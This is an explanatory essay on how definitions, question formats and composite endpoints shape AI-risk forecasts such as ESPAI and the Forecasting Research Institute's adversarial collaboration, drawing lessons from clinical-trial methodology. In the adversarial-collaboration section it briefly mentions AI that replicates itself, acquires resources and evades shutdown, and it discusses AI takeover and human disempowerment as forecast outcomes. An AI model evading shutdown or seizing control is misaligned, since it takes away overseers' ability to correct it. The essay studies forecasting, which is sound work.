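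That answer is more useful for choosing what to study than for interpreting a survey. A transhumanist and someone who would be happy with a billion years of village life could give identical probabilities for every event in the table of five futures. But if asked for the probability that humanity loses its potential, the first might say 60% and the second 5%, and their difference in values would appear in the results as a disagreement about what AI will do.

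## Does a sharper definition reduce disagreement?

People can still disagree widely about AI risk when they use the same precise definition. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people with very different views spend eight weeks debating the probability of a single defined outcome. At the end, the two sides were still about 20 percentage points apart, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they meant different things by AI risk. But they gave similar answers when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years.

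### Eight weeks on one definition

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the XPT, where they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

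Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. A collapse was unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below one million or its annual output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls that paired a sceptic with a concerned participant, where each had to summarise the other's views. They then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by about 2030 and whose answers would shift their beliefs about 2100.

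The median sceptic's forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. By the end, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%, so the two ranges still didn't overlap. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

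Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap for the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

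Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large mammals when humans arrived.

Participants had to interpret even this definition. One sceptic raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. They then lowered it to 0.2%, partly after working out that an economy that small implied the deaths of about 85% of people. One of the concerned participants went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that leaves humans alive, which they thought 10% likely. They showed no sign of being less afraid of losing control to AI.

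The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether humanity had entered a permanent dystopia or lost its potential. One critic said the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover, because they thought the economy would boom and some humans would survive. The sharper wording made the forecasts easier to compare but left out much of what some people fear.

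### Six bad outcomes over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also surveyed both groups about other long-term outcomes. It combined six of them into a broader set of severe harms, worded so that no two could both happen. These are the median forecasts for each by 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
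| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction that neither humans nor AI intended | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, cut the population to below 50% of its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to cause great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI that humans did not direct to lower it | 1% | 2.5% |

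"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The last two outcomes count only if the population stays at or above half its 2023 level. The well-being score is the average rating that people in the median country give their own lives, measured as in the World Happiness Report. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7, so the score would have to fall a long way to meet the threshold, though not so far that everyone was miserable.

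Changing the outcome and then the horizon had a large effect on the gap:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

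The two measures of disagreement can move in opposite directions. Replacing existential catastrophe with the six outcomes, while keeping the 2100 deadline, cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from 167 to less than 5 but widens the gap between them by about seven percentage points. The groups are close on both measures only at the thousand-year horizon.

These results partly support the view that people are talking past each other. The sceptics mostly expected harm from AI to come later, giving the six outcomes a 12% chance between 2100 and 2200 and a 20% chance between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group gave those periods 3% and 1%, because they expected most of the danger before 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters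 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that both groups were worried but disagreed strongly about timing.

The groups also disagreed about which kind of harm was more likely. By 2100, the sceptics' medians add up to 6.5% for the two kinds of low well-being and 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction. The concerned group's add up to 3% for low well-being and 15.5% for extinction. Medians don't add exactly, but the sceptics clearly considered low well-being more likely than extinction, and the concerned group thought the opposite. The sceptics even thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did that people would use AI to make the world miserable. The composite brings the totals closer partly because it includes the harm each group considers most likely.

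The thousand-year figures are also rougher than they look. Rosenberg and colleagues got 40% and 30% by subtracting each group's median for "none of these" from 100%. Adding the sceptics' medians for the three periods instead gives nearly 40%, which would make the groups almost identical. But at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes than the median sceptic's 70%. With only 11 people in each group, neither difference is precise.

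The evidence for real disagreement is in the first three rows. The two sides' estimates still differed widely when they considered the same outcome by the same date, whether that outcome was the end of civilisation or the death of most people. However, the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how much ordinary disagreement about AI comes from definitions.

### Same outcome, different question format

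Two estimates can differ for reasons other than their definitions. The clearest example is the XPT team's survey of college graduates about the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer from 912 respondents was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the team gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

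| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

This gap between median answers is far larger than any produced by the differences in definition discussed so far, even though the outcome and the deadline stayed the same.

The lower answers aren't necessarily better. People who want to say "very unlikely" may settle on 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, but the examples may have pulled them just as strongly towards one in millions. Because the team changed the examples and the response format together, the experiment can't separate their effects. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) also warns that the 1-in-X format can mislead readers, who may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the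 bigger number.

Judgements of small probabilities are unstable in any format. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but overestimate its chance when asked to think about it. Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such events.

The effect is probably weaker among specialists, who have often already settled on a number, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But nobody gave the tournament's forecasters both formats. Even if the factor by which their answers fell were a thousand times smaller than the public's, it would still be several hundred.

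### Naming the parts

How a question describes an outcome can matter even when the description covers exactly the same events. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, according to how much evidence, or "support", each description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for one description and s(B) the support for the alternative, then

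judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event into named parts, known as unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked. This increases the support for the event and so its judged probability.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students about causes of death in the United States. One group put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. The three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes", but their estimates add up to 73%.

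A survey of AI catastrophe could produce the same mismatch. Suppose one group gives 5% to "AI causes a catastrophe", while another gives 3% to an AI-designed pandemic, 2% to a war started by AI and 2% to every other route. The second group's estimates total 7%, compared with the first group's 5%. If naming one route makes it vivid enough, people could give that route alone a higher estimate than AI catastrophe as a whole. This could explain why ESPAI respondents gave higher answers when the question mentioned human inability to control AI.

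Unpacking an outcome into its possible causes can also lower estimates of its probability. In 13 experiments published in 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor told some people the total probability of an outcome and gave others the probability of each possible cause as well. Those who saw the separate, smaller numbers judged the outcome less likely. So although listing routes to catastrophe may raise a survey's estimates, putting a small probability beside each route might lower them.

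### Dividing up the possibilities

The number of options matters too. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to divide the reasons a car might fail to start among several categories. With a full list, people gave about 8% to "all other problems". The researchers then removed three categories, so "other" now covered them too. Its share should have risen to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%.

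Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a partial explanation in 2005. They argued that people start by giving every listed option an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided up. Fox and Clemen called this partition dependence. In the car study, equal shares would give 57% to the four relevant categories on the full list of seven, but 25% to "other" on the short list of four. People may also have forgotten the missing causes, but Fox and Clemen's experiments showed that forgetting can't fully explain the effect. They found partition dependence even among leading experts in decision analysis, though knowing more about the subject reduced it.

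Partition dependence could make nested answers incoherent. Suppose someone thinks an "extremely bad" outcome is 4% likely and extinction, one example of it, 3% likely. Suppose too that each answer is 80% belief and 20% equal share. With five options the equal share is 20%, and with a yes-or-no question it is 50%:

extremely bad, one of five options: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%

extinction, yes or no: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%

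The narrower outcome gets the higher estimate. ESPAI's means differ in the same direction, with a lower mean for the five-way question than for the questions about extinction or disempowerment. But an effect this strong can't apply to everyone, because it would rule out answers below 10% to a yes-or-no question, and about half of ESPAI's respondents gave such answers. AI Impacts has found that answers are sensitive to framing, so it keeps asking about several topics in more than one way.

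The adversarial collaboration may show a similar effect. The thousand-year question had four options: three periods in which one of the six outcomes might happen, and "none". Splitting the probability equally among them would put 75% on a bad outcome, so the format may have raised the sceptics' 30%. The sceptics seem to have resisted this effect when forecasting for 2100, because they gave each kind of extinction only a few hundredths of a percent on a question with 11 options. But they had spent weeks thinking about extinction by 2100, and probably much less time on the year 3000.

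### How much of a gap comes from the definition

Even when both groups have answered both questions, the share of a gap that comes from the definition depends on which group's answers are used to calculate it. Suppose one survey asks only the concerned group about the six outcomes by 2100 and gets 35%, while another asks only the sceptics about existential catastrophe and gets 0.12%. The gap is about 35 points. Asking the sceptics the broader question instead would reduce it by 7.5 points, or about a fifth, whereas asking the concerned group the narrower question would reduce it by 15 points, or more than two-fifths.

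The choice of question matters even more when disagreement is measured as a ratio. The ratio starts at about 290. Asking everyone the broader question cuts it to 4.6, but asking everyone the narrower one cuts it only to 167. A writer could use the same data to argue that the definition explains most of the disagreement or hardly any of it.

Real surveys usually provide less information than this. They differ in respondents, outcome and format, so the change of definition might explain all of a twofold difference between their estimates or none of it. If the narrower outcome has the higher estimate, with the same cause, horizon and condition, the definition can't explain the difference, which must come from the respondents, the format or how people read the question.

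## What did clinical trials learn about composite endpoints?

A question about "extinction or disempowerment" combines several outcomes into one, as many drug trials do. A heart trial may count any patient who dies, has a heart attack, has a stroke or goes into hospital. Trialists call this a composite endpoint. Because doctors use trial results to treat people, medical researchers have worked out when composite endpoints mislead, and have checked hundreds of published trials to see how often this happens.

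### Why trials bundle outcomes

Heart trials use composite endpoints mainly because heart patients die much less often than they used to. A trial's power to detect a benefit depends mostly on how many events happen in it, so a trial that counts only deaths needs more patients as deaths become rarer. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024) calculate how many more in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*. In a 1986 trial, 13% of patients in the control group died in hospital after a major heart attack. At that rate, a trial would have needed about 3,000 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that cut such deaths by 30%. By 1993, a better clot-dissolving treatment had brought mortality down to 6.3%, and the same trial would have needed about 6,300 patients to reach the 338 deaths required to show the effect. At this lower death rate, a trial of a drug that cut deaths by only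 10%, which Dayan and colleagues consider a more realistic aim, would need more than 63,000 patients.

Adding heart attacks, strokes and hospital admissions to the deaths gives researchers more events, so they can run a smaller and shorter trial.

Bundling also lets researchers run one statistical test instead of several. By convention, a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when the treatment does nothing. With four independent tests, one each for deaths, strokes, heart attacks and admissions, the chance of at least one false positive is

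1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

Researchers can correct for this by setting a stricter standard for each test, but then they are more likely to miss a real benefit. With a composite they need only one test, and they don't have to decide which outcome matters most.

### How a mild component can drive the result

A composite normally counts every event equally, so the most common component influences the result most. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a trial of gamma radiation in 120 patients. Each patient had a bypass graft that had narrowed again inside a stent, the mesh tube that holds a vessel open. The composite consisted of death from cardiac causes, one type of heart attack, and revascularisation of the same vessel (a procedure to restore its blood flow).

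| Event | Placebo | Gamma radiation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or heart attack | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Revascularisation | 37 | 17 | 20 |
| Composite | 43 | 22 | 21 |

Radiation roughly halved the composite of death, heart attack and revascularisation, but 20 of the 21 events it prevented were repeat procedures. The trial provides almost no information about radiation's effect on deaths or heart attacks, yet many readers given only the composite result would conclude that radiation saves lives.

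The fall in the composite is an average of the falls in its components, weighted by their share of the events in the placebo group. Deaths and heart attacks fell by 17% and repeat procedures by 54%, so

(6/43) × 17% + (37/43) × 54% ≈ 49%

Repeat procedures get 86% of the weight because they happened more often. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* reports a similar pattern in chronic kidney disease trials, where the bias from bundling depended on how common the reference event was and how large the overall effect was, not on the number or type of components.

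Most trials also count only a patient's first event, and compare how soon it comes in each group. Dayan and colleagues invented a trial to show how this can mislead. Each group has 91 patients, of whom 49 have an event. In the control group, all 49 are hospitalised in the first 50 days. In the treated group, all 49 die, but after day 100. The standard analysis gives a hazard ratio of 0.68, meaning that the treated patients' risk of an event at any given time is about a third lower, because their events came later. The result just misses statistical significance, but it favours a treatment after which more than half the patients died. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) describes many alternatives, but says that trialists don't use them widely.

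### Three tests for a composite

Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials*, proposed three questions for doctors to ask before relying on a composite:

1. Are the components of similar importance to patients?
2. Did the more and less important components happen about equally often?
3. Is the treatment likely to reduce each component by a similar proportion, judging by both the biology and the results?

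They apply the questions to the case of a 76-year-old man who has disabling chest pain from heart disease despite taking five kinds of drug. His doctor suggests examining his arteries with a catheter and possibly restoring the blood flow, but he is reluctant. The TIME trial compared this invasive approach with drug treatment in 301 patients like him. In the invasive group, 25.5% died, had a non-fatal heart attack or went into hospital with heart trouble, compared with 64.2% of the drug group. The invasive group did better on two of these three components, with 78 fewer hospital admissions and six fewer heart attacks, but it had five more deaths.

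The composite fails all three tests. Most patients care far more about dying than about a short stay in hospital, and admissions were much more common than deaths or heart attacks. The investigators expected the components to respond differently, since surgery would cause some early deaths but reduce pain and admissions. Five extra deaths among 301 patients could be chance, but the man would want to know about them. He might still choose the procedure to stay out of hospital, although the two groups reported no difference in quality of life after a year.

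The effects on the components were much more similar in the HOPE trial, in which 9,297 people at high risk of heart disease received either ramipril or a placebo. Ramipril reduced all three components of the composite endpoint: cardiovascular deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9% and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. These are relative reductions of 26%, 20% and 32%, so someone who knew only the composite result would have a fairly good idea of the effect on each component.

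A composite can be useful without passing every test. If patients cared equally about all the components, it wouldn't matter which of them a treatment prevented. And if a treatment reduced every component by the same proportion, the composite would fall by that proportion too, so its result would hold for each component, however much they differed in importance.

Few composites can rely on the first test alone. *Are component endpoints equal?* (Vaanholt, Kok and colleagues, 2018) reports that 81% of 160 heart patients rejected the practice of weighting all components equally. As a group, the patients also rated a disabling stroke as worse than death, so we can't safely assume that death is always the worst component.

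A good biological argument doesn't guarantee that a composite will pass the third test either. The LIFE trial compared two blood pressure drugs, losartan and atenolol, using much the same components as HOPE. Patients on losartan had 25% fewer strokes and 11% fewer cardiovascular deaths than those on atenolol, but 7% more heart attacks. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (Baracaldo-Santamaría, Feliciano-Alfonso and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the effect on strokes was clear. Yet the trial's investigators concluded that losartan prevented more cardiovascular illness and death. The DREAM trial of the drug rosiglitazone used an odder composite, "diabetes or death". This outcome occurred in 11.6% of people on the drug and 26.0% on placebo, but the difference came from diabetes, and the drug did not reduce deaths.

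### How often published trials fail the tests

Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed 114 heart trials that six leading journals published between January 2002 and June 2003. Eleven doctors sorted the components of the trials' composite endpoints into five levels of importance, from death down to minor events such as ordinary chest pain. Of the 84 composites with enough data, 54% had components that differed moderately or greatly in both their importance and the treatment's effect on them. Only 14% had little or no difference in either.

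The milder events were more common and also responded better to treatment. Across the trials, treatment reduced deaths by 8% and minor events by 33%. For 46 composites with clearly unequal components, the review calculated what happened as it added the milder ones:

| Events included | Median share of control patients with an event | Median relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Death and critical events | 2.5% | 13% |
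| Major events added | 8.7% | 17% |
| Moderate and minor events added | 21.7% | 24% |

Treatment had a statistically significant effect on 27 of these 46 composites. Without the moderate and minor events, only seven would have been significant. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a trial with fewer events has less power even if the treatment works equally well on all of them. The larger reductions for milder events in the table are better evidence that those events exaggerated the benefit. *Contribution of individual components to composite*, a larger review, found that 316 of 689 heart trials used a composite. About 90% of those included death, but death contributed less than any other component to the estimated effect, and revascularisation contributed the most.

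In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) reviewed 40 trials from 2008 that used composite outcomes, about a quarter of them outside cardiology. They judged that the components were of unequal importance in 28 trials, 20 of which combined death with hospital admission. Only one trial gave a good reason for its choice of components. In 13, the definition of the composite outcome changed between the abstract, the methods and the results. One trial's table counted a death only if the patient had no other listed event first, so it left out the death of a patient who had already developed a skin complication.

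Researchers can also search many possible combinations for a favourable one. Nine outcomes can form 502 composites, and about 25 of these would look significant by chance. In four of the 40 trials, the researchers had created the composite afterwards, and in three of those the original composite had shown no significant effect.

In 16 trials, treatment significantly affected the composite but not its most important component. The abstracts of 11 of these trials wrongly implied that it had affected both. Two joined the components with "and" instead of "or", and nine gave the composite a general name such as "major cardiovascular events". Newspapers, and sometimes ESPAI's own team, similarly presented answers to the survey's question about extinction or disempowerment as if they were about extinction alone.

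### One name, several definitions

Cardiologists often call their composite "major adverse cardiac events", or MACE, as if it were a standard measure. *The Problem With Composite End Points in Cardiovascular Studies* (Kip, Hollabaugh and colleagues, 2008) found that the events included in MACE varied substantially from study to study. It then applied three definitions of MACE to a year of follow-up data from the same 6,922 patients, all of whom had received at least one drug-coated stent. The definitions gave markedly different results in comparisons between patients who had had an acute heart attack and those who hadn't, and between patients who had stents in several places and those treated in only one.

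The patients and what happened to them were the same each time, so only the definition can explain the different results. Kip and colleagues advised researchers to stop using the term MACE and to build separate composites for safety and effectiveness.

Researchers went on using major adverse cardiovascular events as a composite endpoint. The usual definition combines cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. A 2021 review, *Major adverse cardiovascular event definitions used in observational analysis of administrative databases*, found that only five of 58 studies had used it. In 2026, the review *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* still had to sort studies by whether their definitions were narrow, standard or broad. It classed the usual three-part definition as "narrow" and used "standard" for one that also includes revascularisation.

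Even a trial's result can depend on how its endpoint is defined. The TRACER trial tested a drug for patients with acute heart disease, and its primary endpoint added urgent revascularisation and unstable angina, a dangerous kind of chest pain, to the usual three parts. Kristensen, Pareek and colleagues (2022), in *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints*, note that the drug had a significant effect on the three-part endpoint but not on the longer one. Adding events that a treatment barely affects can dilute the measured effect, so a composite with more events does not always have more statistical power.

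P(doom) is harder to interpret than MACE. A careful reader can usually find out which events a cardiology paper counted as MACE, but most people who state a p(doom) never list the outcomes they include.

### The case for composites and the regulators' response

There are good arguments for keeping some composites, although Cordoba and colleagues think trialists should generally avoid them. Dayan and colleagues value composites for giving an overall picture of a treatment when it affects all the components in the same direction. Composites have also improved care. In the PLATO trial, 9.8% of patients on ticagrelor died of vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 11.7% on an older drug. Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues judge that this composite passes all three tests, and European guidelines now recommend ticagrelor over the older drug.

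Another argument for composite endpoints is that some outcomes rule out others. A patient who dies can no longer have a stroke, so a drug that killed people early could appear to prevent strokes. Researchers can avoid that mistake by counting deaths and strokes together.

Combining outcomes also makes sense when nobody can reliably tell them apart. Cordoba and colleagues accepted only one trial's reasoning for using a composite. That trial studied intravenous catheters and combined inflammation of the vein with leakage into the surrounding tissue. Leakage is easy to diagnose but may result from inflammation that staff have missed. Either way, the catheter has failed and a nurse has to replace it.

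Regulators accept composite endpoints, including some whose components differ greatly in seriousness. They approved the heart failure drug sacubitril–valsartan after a trial that counted either cardiovascular death or a first hospital admission for heart failure. They can also approve cancer drugs for improving "progression-free survival", the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies. Critics object that longer progression-free survival doesn't necessarily mean a better quality of life. When a component only stands in for something patients care about, regulators usually require earlier evidence that it predicts a real benefit, according to Baracaldo-Santamaría and colleagues.

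The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also tried to make the definitions more uniform. Kristensen and colleagues report that in 2008 the FDA recommended the three-part version of MACE for checking whether diabetes drugs harm the heart, while allowing companies to add outcomes such as urgent revascularisation. In 2017 an initiative set up by the FDA proposed standard definitions for individual events. For example, an admission for unstable angina has to meet four criteria, including that it was unscheduled and came within 24 hours of the latest symptoms.

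Strict criteria matter most for events that depend on a doctor's judgement. In the REDUCE-IT trial, which used the 2017 criteria, a committee reviewed the events that local doctors had reported. The committee and the doctors agreed on almost every death but on only 53% of unstable angina cases, of which the doctors had reported 283 and the committee counted 108. A survey that combines extinction with disempowerment similarly mixes a clear event with a disputable one.

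### The three tests applied to AI surveys

ESPAI's question seems designed to pass the first test. If disempowerment counts only when it is "similarly permanent and severe", the components are about equally bad by definition. By Montori and colleagues' reasoning, it then shouldn't matter much how the 5% median is split between them.

However, a trial's investigators apply one rule to every patient, whereas each ESPAI respondent decides which losses are as severe as extinction. Every answer passes the first test by the respondent's own values, but the survey's median combines probabilities of different events. A policymaker who thinks a comfortable life without power is much better than extinction can't tell how many respondents included that outcome.

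Nobody can apply the second test to ESPAI, because it has never included separate questions about the components. Katja Grace suspects that extinction makes up a small part of the total. If so, the 5% resembles the result of the gamma radiation trial, in that the outcome that gets the most attention accounts for little of the total. Nearly a third of the trials that Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed also didn't publish complete component data, but their investigators could have found it in the trial records.

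For the third test, the "treatment" could be a safety policy or slower AI progress. The question is then whether it would change every component by the same factor. Consider two policies, with invented numbers:

| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Policy A | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| Policy B | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Policy A might restrict the equipment people need to make a pandemic virus. Policy B might spread control of advanced AI among many countries, making it harder for one regime to dominate the world but giving more people the means to cause a disaster. Policy B does better on the composite, even though it raises the probability of extinction by half. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than disempowerment should probably prefer Policy A. The man considering surgery faced the same problem, since the option with the better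 composite result also had more deaths.

LEAP's "50 deaths or $100 billion" clearly fails the first test. If the two thresholds are equally serious, each death is equivalent to a loss of $2 billion, far more than any health service would pay to save a life. The MIT rubric puts the same $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer dashboard uses "100,000 deaths or $220 billion", which implies $2.2 million per death. The researchers may not have meant their thresholds as exchange rates, but anyone who uses the combined probability to measure severity is treating them that way.

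It's unclear whether the LEAP question passes the second test. The forecasters' most common guesses were a cyberattack or a failure of critical infrastructure, and either could reach the death threshold or the damage threshold first. The question fails the third test, because better safety rules for self-driving vehicles would prevent deaths but do little to stop an attack on banks. Despite these failures, the question is well suited to someone who only wants to know when AI will cause its first major disaster of any kind.

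The MIT rubric may fail the first test too, since Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its levels may not be equivalent across the ten kinds of harm. They collected estimates with and without mitigation, which is the kind of evidence the third test needs. For five of the most severe risks, mitigation lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe by between 39% and 58%. That range is narrower than the one in the LIFE trial, but the reductions are for whole risks, such as misalignment or the centralisation of power, not for separate kinds of harm. The experts could have given the same answers whether they expected mitigation to prevent most of the deaths and few of the financial losses, or the reverse.

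Faster AI progress probably doesn't affect small and large disasters equally. LEAP's median expert thinks AI is five times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is rapid as if it is slow. The probability of the smaller disaster could also be five times as high only if it were 20% or less in the slow scenario, since it can't exceed 100%. That seems unlikely, because the estimate is 62% when no pace of progress is assumed. In heart trials, the mild components tend to make a treatment look better at preventing deaths than it is. In a survey that combined small and enormous disasters, the small ones could instead hide how sharply faster progress raises the risk of the worst outcomes.

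Extending the deadline can also change the components by different factors. When the XPT's deadline moved from 2050 to 2100, the superforecasters' median probability of AI killing a tenth of humanity rose about threefold, while their median for extinction rose about thirteenfold. The AI experts' medians both rose two- to threefold. In a composite of the two outcomes, extinction's share would therefore have grown a lot for the superforecasters and changed very little for the experts.

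### Where the analogy breaks down

The best reason for using composites in medicine doesn't apply to surveys. In a trial, each death or hospital admission is an observation, and more observations give a more precise estimate of what the treatment does. No AI catastrophe of the kind ESPAI asks about has happened, so the survey's observations are the respondents' answers. The precision of the average depends on how many people answer and how much they disagree. With 1,321 respondents and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, the standard error of ESPAI's mean is

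23 / √1321 ≈ 0.6 percentage points

If AI Impacts had asked the same people about extinction alone, the event would have been less probable, but the survey would not have needed more respondents to measure their average belief. The survey would still measure belief, so neither a larger sample nor a broader outcome would provide new evidence about the future.

The problem of multiple tests, where each extra outcome gives a useless drug another chance to look effective, also mostly disappears in surveys. Asking for two probabilities instead of one does take more of the respondents' time, and it may influence their answers, because naming the parts of an outcome can raise the total probability people give it. People also estimate very small probabilities badly. A composite may help with this, because a broader outcome is more likely to fall in a range they can handle. This advantage is real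 but much weaker than reducing a trial from 63,000 patients to a few thousand.

A trial also has a control group, so researchers can compare how often each component happens with and without the treatment. The world will get only one course of AI progress, and survey respondents can only imagine a slower or safer one. When applied to a survey, the second and third tests therefore check what forecasters believe about the components and about the effect of a policy. A survey could pass both tests because all its respondents shared the same mistaken theory.

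The argument about outcomes that rule each other out does carry over. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of extinction by 2100, and thinks that if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance of permanent disempowerment. The probability of surviving in a disempowered state is

60% × 80% = 48%

The forecaster thinks there is only a 12% chance that humans survive and keep control. A reader who sees only the 48% could conclude that the forecaster gives humans about an even chance of keeping control. The 88% composite makes the low chance much clearer than either component does, so there is a good case for publishing it alongside them.

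Cordoba and colleagues say trialists should ideally report every possible combination of events, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 rows for n components. ESPAI would need at most three rows: extinction alone, disempowerment alone, and disempowerment followed by extinction. A table for the ten kinds of harm in the MIT rubric would need 1,023 rows for each of the 24 risks. No expert could fill that in, but an expert could reasonably give separate estimates for a million deaths and a $100 billion loss.

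## How can outcomes of unequal severity be weighted or ranked?

Separate probabilities for extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disasters don't show which of two forecasts is worse overall. Medical researchers face the same problem when one treatment causes fewer deaths and another fewer strokes. They can give each outcome a severity weight, a number for how bad it is compared with the others, or rank the outcomes by importance and compare patients by that ranking.

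### Where weights come from

*Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* (Reed and Gouda, 2025) reports that trials have mostly relied on small groups of clinicians to weight or rank outcomes. Some use a Delphi panel, and others borrow weights from cost-effectiveness studies. Surveys can reach more people, including patients. They may ask people to rate each event on a scale where death is 100, divide a fixed number of points among events, choose between imaginary treatments, or pick the best and worst events from short lists.

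Vaanholt and colleagues asked Dutch heart patients to choose the least bad and the worst outcome in each of six sets of four. On a scale where death within a day counts as 1, the choices of the 147 patients who completed the task gave a disabling stroke a weight of 1.21, a disabling heart attack 0.73, recurrent chest pain 0.30, a repeat bypass operation 0.12 and a repeat stent procedure 0.008.

These weights would greatly change the result of the gamma radiation trial, in which 20 of the 21 prevented events were repeat procedures. If all 20 were stent procedures, preventing them would count as much as preventing 0.16 of a death (20 × 0.008).

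Patients and researchers can disagree a lot, though. In an American survey, 785 heart patients and 164 authors of heart trials each divided 25 points among five events. These are their average weights, again with death at 1:

| Event | Patients | Trial authors |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Stroke | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| Procedure to restore blood flow | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Hospital stay for chest pain | 0.28 | 0.13 |

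Relative to death, patients rated every other event about twice as high as the trial authors did. Patients also disagreed with one another. Those under 45 gave stroke a weight of 0.41, while those aged 85 or over gave it 3.64.

The weights also depend on how people are asked for them. The American patients thought a repeat procedure was about half as bad as death, whereas the Dutch patients gave a repeat stent a weight of 0.008, a sixtyfold difference. The descriptions of the procedures differed, but people asked to divide points among events probably also tend to give each event a few. Anyone who asked the public to weight AI catastrophes would have to expect at least this much variation, since nobody has experienced the outcomes.

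The choice of weights can change the result of a trial. In *A patient-centered composite endpoint weighting technique for orthopaedic trauma research* (2019), Udogwu, Howe and colleagues asked 396 fracture patients for their preferences and applied the resulting weights to an invented trial. Treatment A led to fewer deep infections than treatment B (61 against 91) and fewer bone-healing problems (30 against 55), but more superficial infections (98 against 42). An ordinary analysis found no difference. When superficial infections counted for about a fifth as much as deep ones, and each patient could have more than one event, treatment A did clearly better, with a hazard ratio of 0.72. An analysis that only ranked the patients found no significant difference.

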